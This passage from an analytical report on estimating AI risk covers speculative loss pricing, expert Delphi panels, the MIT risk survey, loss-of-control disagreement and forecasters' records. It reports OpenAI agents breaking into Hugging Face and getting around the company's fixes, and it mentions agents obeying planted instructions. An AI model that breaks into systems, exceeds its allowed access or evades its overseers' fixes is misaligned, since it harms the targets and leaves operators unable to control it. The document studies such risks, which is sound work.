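SaferAI had hoped to use the method for loss of control as well, but is now taking a more qualitative approach to that risk. The formula is hard to apply to loss of control because there is no history without AI to use as a baseline, as there is for cyberattacks. The formula also starts with the number of attackers, and there were no human attackers when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

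### Pricing events that nobody has seen

SaferAI's choice of scenarios favours attacks that have been common in the past. In *Dark speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a method for events that have never happened, in which scenario writers and insurance underwriters work separately. After each story, the organisers would add the underwriters' figures to a running total, publish the total with the story, and commission another story.

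The mathematics comes from insurance. In a *compound Poisson process*, the total loss up to time *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events so far, which arrive at random at an average rate of λ (lambda) per year, and each Z is the loss from one event. If the average loss is ξ (xi), the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. The company in the original example has three leaks a year on average, at €40,000 each, so its expected loss is €120,000 a year. One good year can be misleading, because under this model the company would still have a 5 per cent chance of a year with no leaks.

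For events that have occurred, an analyst can estimate λ by dividing the number of events by the years of observation, and ξ by averaging the losses. For imagined events there is nothing to count, so the underwriters' estimates take the place of data. The *process-knowable risk estimate* adds the two together:

estimate = (λ × ξ for observed events) + (λ × ξ for imagined events)

Suppose the company has seen its assistant send misaddressed mail, which costs €10,000 a year. A writer then imagines someone tampering with the model itself. Underwriters estimate that this has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would cost €2 million, which adds €20,000 to the expected annual cost and brings it to €30,000. An analyst who relied on experience and had only a one in four chance of thinking of the tampering would count, on average, €5,000 of the €20,000, making their estimate €15,000 too low.

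Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the analyst who doesn't speculate always underestimates the expected loss. But they measure the shortfall against their own estimate, so the conclusion holds for the true risk only if the underwriters are right on average. If tampering costs €20,000 a year and the underwriters say €200,000, the analyst who never thought of it is off by €20,000 and the one who followed the procedure is off by €180,000. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that anxious underwriters could trigger an unjustified ban on a technology, but maintain that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios. The tampering example contradicts this.

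The model also assumes that events occur independently, so an attack today doesn't make another tomorrow more likely. Real attacks often cluster, as attempts to exploit the PHP flaws did once the fixes were public. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and add that damage can spread, for instance from power grids to financial markets. They think the case for speculation still holds and that a more complicated model could include such links.

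For composite scenarios, the greater difficulty is that the estimate adds up the costs of separate events and ignores how one event changes the damage from another. If one scenario covers hostile mail and another covers a careless assistant, adding their costs will miss the extra damage when the two occur together. Someone has to write the combination as a separate scenario, and the underwriters have to price it that way.

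### Broad bands and single figures

Wisakanto and colleagues place their broad likelihood bands in a matrix with levels of severity. To choose a band, they use a short chain:

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse given the ability) × P(harm given misuse)

Estimating three probabilities leaves fewer places for small errors to build up than SaferAI's longer chains do. But each probability covers a lot, and an expert can't say much about "harm given misuse" without picturing particular steps. SaferAI faced the same choice between broad and narrow questions. Murray and colleagues found that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from. They also warn that a detailed model can leave out paths that experts may allow for when they answer a broad question.

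Using likelihood bands avoids arguments over decimals, but a mistake about dependence can still put a scenario in the wrong band. On the British register's scale, the office scenario belongs in the lowest band, below 0.2 per cent, if the three failures are independent. Accounting for the poorly informed deployers moves it up two bands.

Bands are also awkward to calculate with. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 and 10 per cent, the probability of the whole chain is between 0.0001 and 0.1 per cent, a thousandfold range. The chance that at least one of twenty separate scenarios in the register's lowest band occurs could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4 per cent. It would be more useful to report the office result as "0.1 to 2 per cent, depending mainly on whether the failures share a cause", because readers would then know the range and what to investigate.

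### The objection of false precision

Many people would object to putting numbers on these scenarios. A probability that comes from nine experts, a language model and two sets of hacking puzzles may look like a measurement. Readers of a summary for a minister or a board will remember the figure and forget the warnings. An error range can make this worse, because it covers only the uncertainty the researchers thought to include.

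The usual alternative to a numerical estimate is to call a risk "significant" or "low", which is still a guess. Two people can agree that a risk is low when one means 1 in 20 and the other means 1 in 10,000. Using numbers makes the disagreement visible and allows the estimates to be checked against events. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and the damage doesn't rise, something in the model is wrong. One of their models predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, ransom attacks per criminal group will increase substantially, enough for firms that track cybercrime to notice. A rise wouldn't prove the model right, because attackers, defenders and AI systems are all changing at once, but the absence of a rise would still be informative.

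The nuclear industry's experience supports both sides, because the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of the overall risk of an accident was unreliable but its comparison of causes was useful. In January 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer considered the overall figure reliable. About two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with small faults and human errors, which the study had found to contribute more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had concentrated on.

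Regulators in other industries set numerical limits. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can argue that an aircraft meets this limit because they can test its parts and have records from an enormous number of flights. AI developers have no comparable tests or records, so whether a company met a similar limit would depend mostly on the assumptions it chose. For now, likelihood estimates are more useful for comparing barriers and finding the assumptions that matter most than for certifying that a system is safe.

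Whether the lack of precision matters also depends on the decision. Suppose that a leak would cost a firm €400,000 and that a further check would prevent it. If the three existing barriers fail independently, the expected loss is €400 a year. If the firm is average among those with the shared cause, it is €6,700. A check that costs €200 a year is worth buying under either estimate, and one that costs €10,000 a year isn't worth buying under either. At €2,000, the answer depends on whether the failures are related, so the firm would do better to find out how well it understands its assistant than to make either estimate more precise.

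## Expert panels and the record of past judgements

When there are no past cases to count, likelihood estimates have to come from expert judgement. SaferAI found nine security experts to make estimates for one cyberattack scenario. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recruited 272 experts to rate AI risks of every kind.

### How a Delphi panel works

The MIT team used the *Delphi method*, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer helped to develop at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously, and give their reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, and each expert can revise their own answers. Sharing the reasons clears up misread questions, and anonymity means nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public.

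In an early trial, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The highest answer was a hundred times the lowest at first, but only about twice the lowest by the end. Nobody ever learned the right number, so the trial showed that the method can produce agreement, but not that the agreed answer was correct.

Other researchers have tested Delphi panels on questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these studies and found that the panels were more accurate than a plain average of separate opinions in 12 of them, less accurate in two, and tied in two. However, many of the studies asked students easy factual questions, which is very different from asking specialists about disasters that have never happened.

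### The MIT study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds. About four in five came from Europe or North America, and only nine reported working for a leading AI company.

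The 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, groups them into seven domains.

| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
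| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | Concentration of power; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
| Failures of AI systems | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare; interactions between several AI systems |

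For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a civilisation-scale intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Any one of these was enough, so a financial crash that did more than $100 billion in damage would count even if nobody died.

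They did this for two scenarios. In the first, organisations and governments carried on as they were. In the second, organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Current practices | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
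| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

Under current practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, five were still above 10 per cent: environmental harm (12 per cent), inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), and three in the table. All 24 were at 5 per cent or more.

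These numbers are very high, and they may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and each rated only the risks they specialise in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Some panels were also small, with only 34 people claiming expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency.

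The drop from 21.5 to 12 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the study didn't define the pragmatic efforts. Experts may have imagined anything from a few more safety tests to a treaty.

Experts also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy. They considered information (including telecommunications and data processing), finance and insurance, and national security the most vulnerable. Finance was exposed to fraud, security weaknesses and AI failures, and national security to weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. One panellist thought national security was exposed both as a target for AI-enabled attacks and as a place where an AI failure could set off an international crisis.

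### One risk at a time

That panellist was describing a composite scenario, but the experts in the study rated each risk separately and were not asked how likely a composite one was. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the probability of at least one catastrophe, and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

The correlation matters a great deal. Suppose 18 risks each have exactly a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

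1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 per cent

If a single disaster would count under all 18 headings, the chance is 10 per cent. Some overlap is certain, because an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

An analyst also can't multiply two of the panel's figures to get the likelihood of a composite scenario. The figures give the chance that each risk ends in catastrophe, but estimating a composite scenario requires the chance that one condition makes another more dangerous. Overreliance, for example, came 20th of the 24 risks for severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may notice risks outside their own field more, or may care about things that the severity scale doesn't measure. Some experts may also have thought that overreliance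 makes other risks worse, as it did at the company with the office assistant. A survey of single risks can't distinguish between these explanations.

The organisers of a future panel could ask directly about pairs of risks, such as how much more likely a catastrophic cyberattack would be if most companies let agents act without approval. The 24 risks form 276 pairs, and each pair raises two such questions, one in each direction, so the organisers would have to choose a few dozen. They would also need panellists who know both fields. The study's data are public, so someone could check how many panellists claimed expertise in both overreliance and security weaknesses.

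### What agreement can hide

Saeri and colleagues counted experts as agreeing on how vulnerable a group was only if at least 90 per cent of their answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts met this standard in 81 per cent of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14 per cent of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable". Users and the general public were the groups they most often agreed were vulnerable.

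The study didn't apply this test to the probabilities of catastrophe, on which experts disagreed sharply. The published range around the 21.5 per cent figure, from 16.9 to 26.4, describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. Individual answers can be much further apart.

Even real agreement may only mean that the experts have read the same papers. If two hundred people all rely on one laboratory result, they have only one piece of evidence. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it for different reasons, so the written reasons in a Delphi study can be as useful as the numbers.

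Experts can also agree on a number for opposite reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes wide disagreement about *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider this implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think it could end in human extinction. The report traces the dispute to three conditions, all of which loss of control would require: sufficient ability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity.

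Loss of control is therefore a composite scenario, and a single probability for it does not show what people disagree about. The estimates below come from two invented experts, and each expert's second and third figures assume that the earlier conditions hold.

| | Ability | Harmful tendency | Opportunity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 80% | 5% | 50% | 2% |
| Second expert | 5% | 80% | 50% | 2% |

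A Delphi organiser who asked only for the last column would record perfect agreement. But if an AI system then proved able to evade every attempt to shut it down, the second expert's estimate would rise to 40 per cent and the first expert's to only 2.5 per cent. The organiser could have found this difference in advance by asking about each condition separately.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause loss of control. An incident in July 2026 weakened that judgement. OpenAI's agents got around the company's fixes while breaking into Hugging Face, although staff regained control of them.

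### Four scenarios from 2018

Old scenarios offer another way to check experts' judgement. In February 2018, 26 researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It covered about the next five years and illustrated its warnings with short stories.

In one scenario, software studies the online profile of a woman who manages a robot and shows her an advertisement for a model train set like one she used to own. The brochure she requests contains malware that steals her password. Personalised lures have become routine. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54 per cent of recipients clicked on a link in emails that an AI system had researched and written, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The final step, in which someone buys the password and takes over the robot, has not become a common crime.

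In another story, a criminal gang uses AI to invent new attacks faster than defenders can fix the flaws. The gang's worm locks millions of devices for a $300 ransom, until someone modifies it to destroy data instead. AI systems can now find and exploit unknown flaws, and researchers have built a worm that adapts to each machine, but only in an isolated network. No criminal worm of this kind is known to have locked millions of devices. The damage in the story was hardly a prediction, because WannaCry had demanded $300 from its victims in 2017 and NotPetya had destroyed data a month later.

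In the third story, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb slips into a ministry in Berlin, recognises the finance minister's face and explodes. No such attack is known. The closest case may be the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020. According to *The New York Times*, Israeli agents used a remote-controlled machine gun with AI that corrected its aim, but a person fired it, and the agents worked for a state with a large budget.

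In the last of the four scenarios, police arrest a man because a computer has predicted from his angry posts and his shopping that he will cause trouble. Part of this was already happening. Days after the report appeared, Human Rights Watch described a system in Xinjiang, China, that combined personal data and flagged people for investigation, some of whom police then detained.

The technical parts of the stories mostly came true, but three of the four complete chains of events did not. This record is not enough to judge whether the researchers were too worried, because they gave no probabilities and meant the stories only to be plausible.

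The combinations the report left out are more revealing. It covered only deliberate harm, which excluded the Medicare break-in, since nobody ordered it. The researchers discussed ways to fool AI systems, such as altered images, and they knew about hostile email. But they didn't combine these with an assistant that reads a company's mail, opens its files and takes orders in plain English, because no such product existed.

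### How forecasters did

Unlike the stories the 2018 researchers wrote, forecasts can be scored. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, expecting within six months things that took six to 18 months.

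The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, but reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd's review is informal and covers a period in which progress sped up, which favours the most optimistic forecasters. Errors were smaller over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The exception was Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI also used, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. This error matters for estimates of the risk from AI-enabled malware, which depend on forecasts of hacking ability.

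Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the AI researcher Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90 per cent confident would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall within more than half of them.

A tournament that began in 2022 gives a more systematic comparison of superforecasters and specialists. It had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from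 the air, so they weren't sceptical about technology in general.

In the tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports using panels. But people who forecast the near future well were about as worried about human extinction as people who forecast it badly. An analyst therefore can't settle a dispute about catastrophe by siding with whoever has the better short-term record.

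### Errors about ability and errors about harm

Experts who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger, because a forecast of harm also depends on whether anyone wants to cause it, what AI systems can access and which barriers hold. Todd, for example, expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred, but he was right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

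In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most of the specialists didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

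They were clearly wrong about ability, but we can't use the test score to check the 1.5 per cent figure, which determines whether they were also wrong about harm. Even if that figure is correct, about 93 out of 100 five-year periods would pass without such an epidemic.

The trial with 153 novices tested a step closer to harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology did, although superforecasters had been worse at predicting AI benchmarks. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large outbreak after seeing the results. They also thought that if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, an outbreak would become only twice as likely, evidently because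 they expected other obstacles to offset part of the gain in ability.

If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecast of the AI's abilities may still have been right, because a barrier held or nobody tried. A panel that records a separate estimate for each step can later find out which one was wrong.

AI systems may make such detailed forecasts affordable. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasters in summer 2026, but not by a statistically significant margin. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, whereas an AI forecaster could answer hundreds of questions in a day. But Alexander lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, and composite scenarios consist largely of such questions.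 Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because "if A happens, B will follow" can't be checked unless A happens.

### Exercises and incident records

People can also prepare for a scenario by acting it out. The best evidence that this improves judgement comes from a 2002 study by Kesten Green, who described six real conflicts to people and asked them to predict the parties' decisions. Those who simply thought about the conflicts were right 28 per cent of the time, and game theory experts were right 37 per cent of the time. When groups of students played the parties and debated the issues, their decisions matched the real ones 64 per cent of the time.

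Exercises are therefore most promising for the human steps in a chain, such as whether an officer would believe an AI summary or a clerk would question an odd reply. They are less useful for the technical steps, since players can't find out through discussion whether an agent will obey a planted instruction. Officials may also fail to act on what an exercise reveals. In 2016 the British exercise Cygnus showed that the country was unprepared for a severe flu pandemic, but officials had carried out only some of its recommendations when Covid arrived.

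Incident databases are supposed to improve judgement by showing how often things go wrong. Some evidence suggests that this kind of information helps. In a four-year forecasting tournament, Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training made people's forecasts 6 to 11 per cent more accurate. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, but it also covered other techniques, so the improvement can't be attributed to that advice alone.

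Incident records are often incomplete. In 2007, researchers compared a British hospital's incident-reporting system with the notes of about 1,000 patients. The notes showed that patients were harmed in 110 admissions, of which the reporting system had recorded six. The public AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press reports, probably misses a larger share, because companies have good reason not to disclose incidents such as the loss of a customer list. Calculating an incident rate also requires knowing how many AI systems were running.

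Databases can still help people prevent harm even if they don't give reliable rates. Wang and colleagues tested warnings that named a hazard and its consequence, and these made agents much less likely to cause the damage. For composite scenarios, a record would be more useful if it listed the conditions as well as the harm: what the agent could open, who approved its actions, what the deployer believed and which barrier failed. Databases should also include near misses. If a clerk at the company stops a reply with the customer list attached, nobody is harmed and no newspaper will report it, but two of the three conditions for a leak were present.
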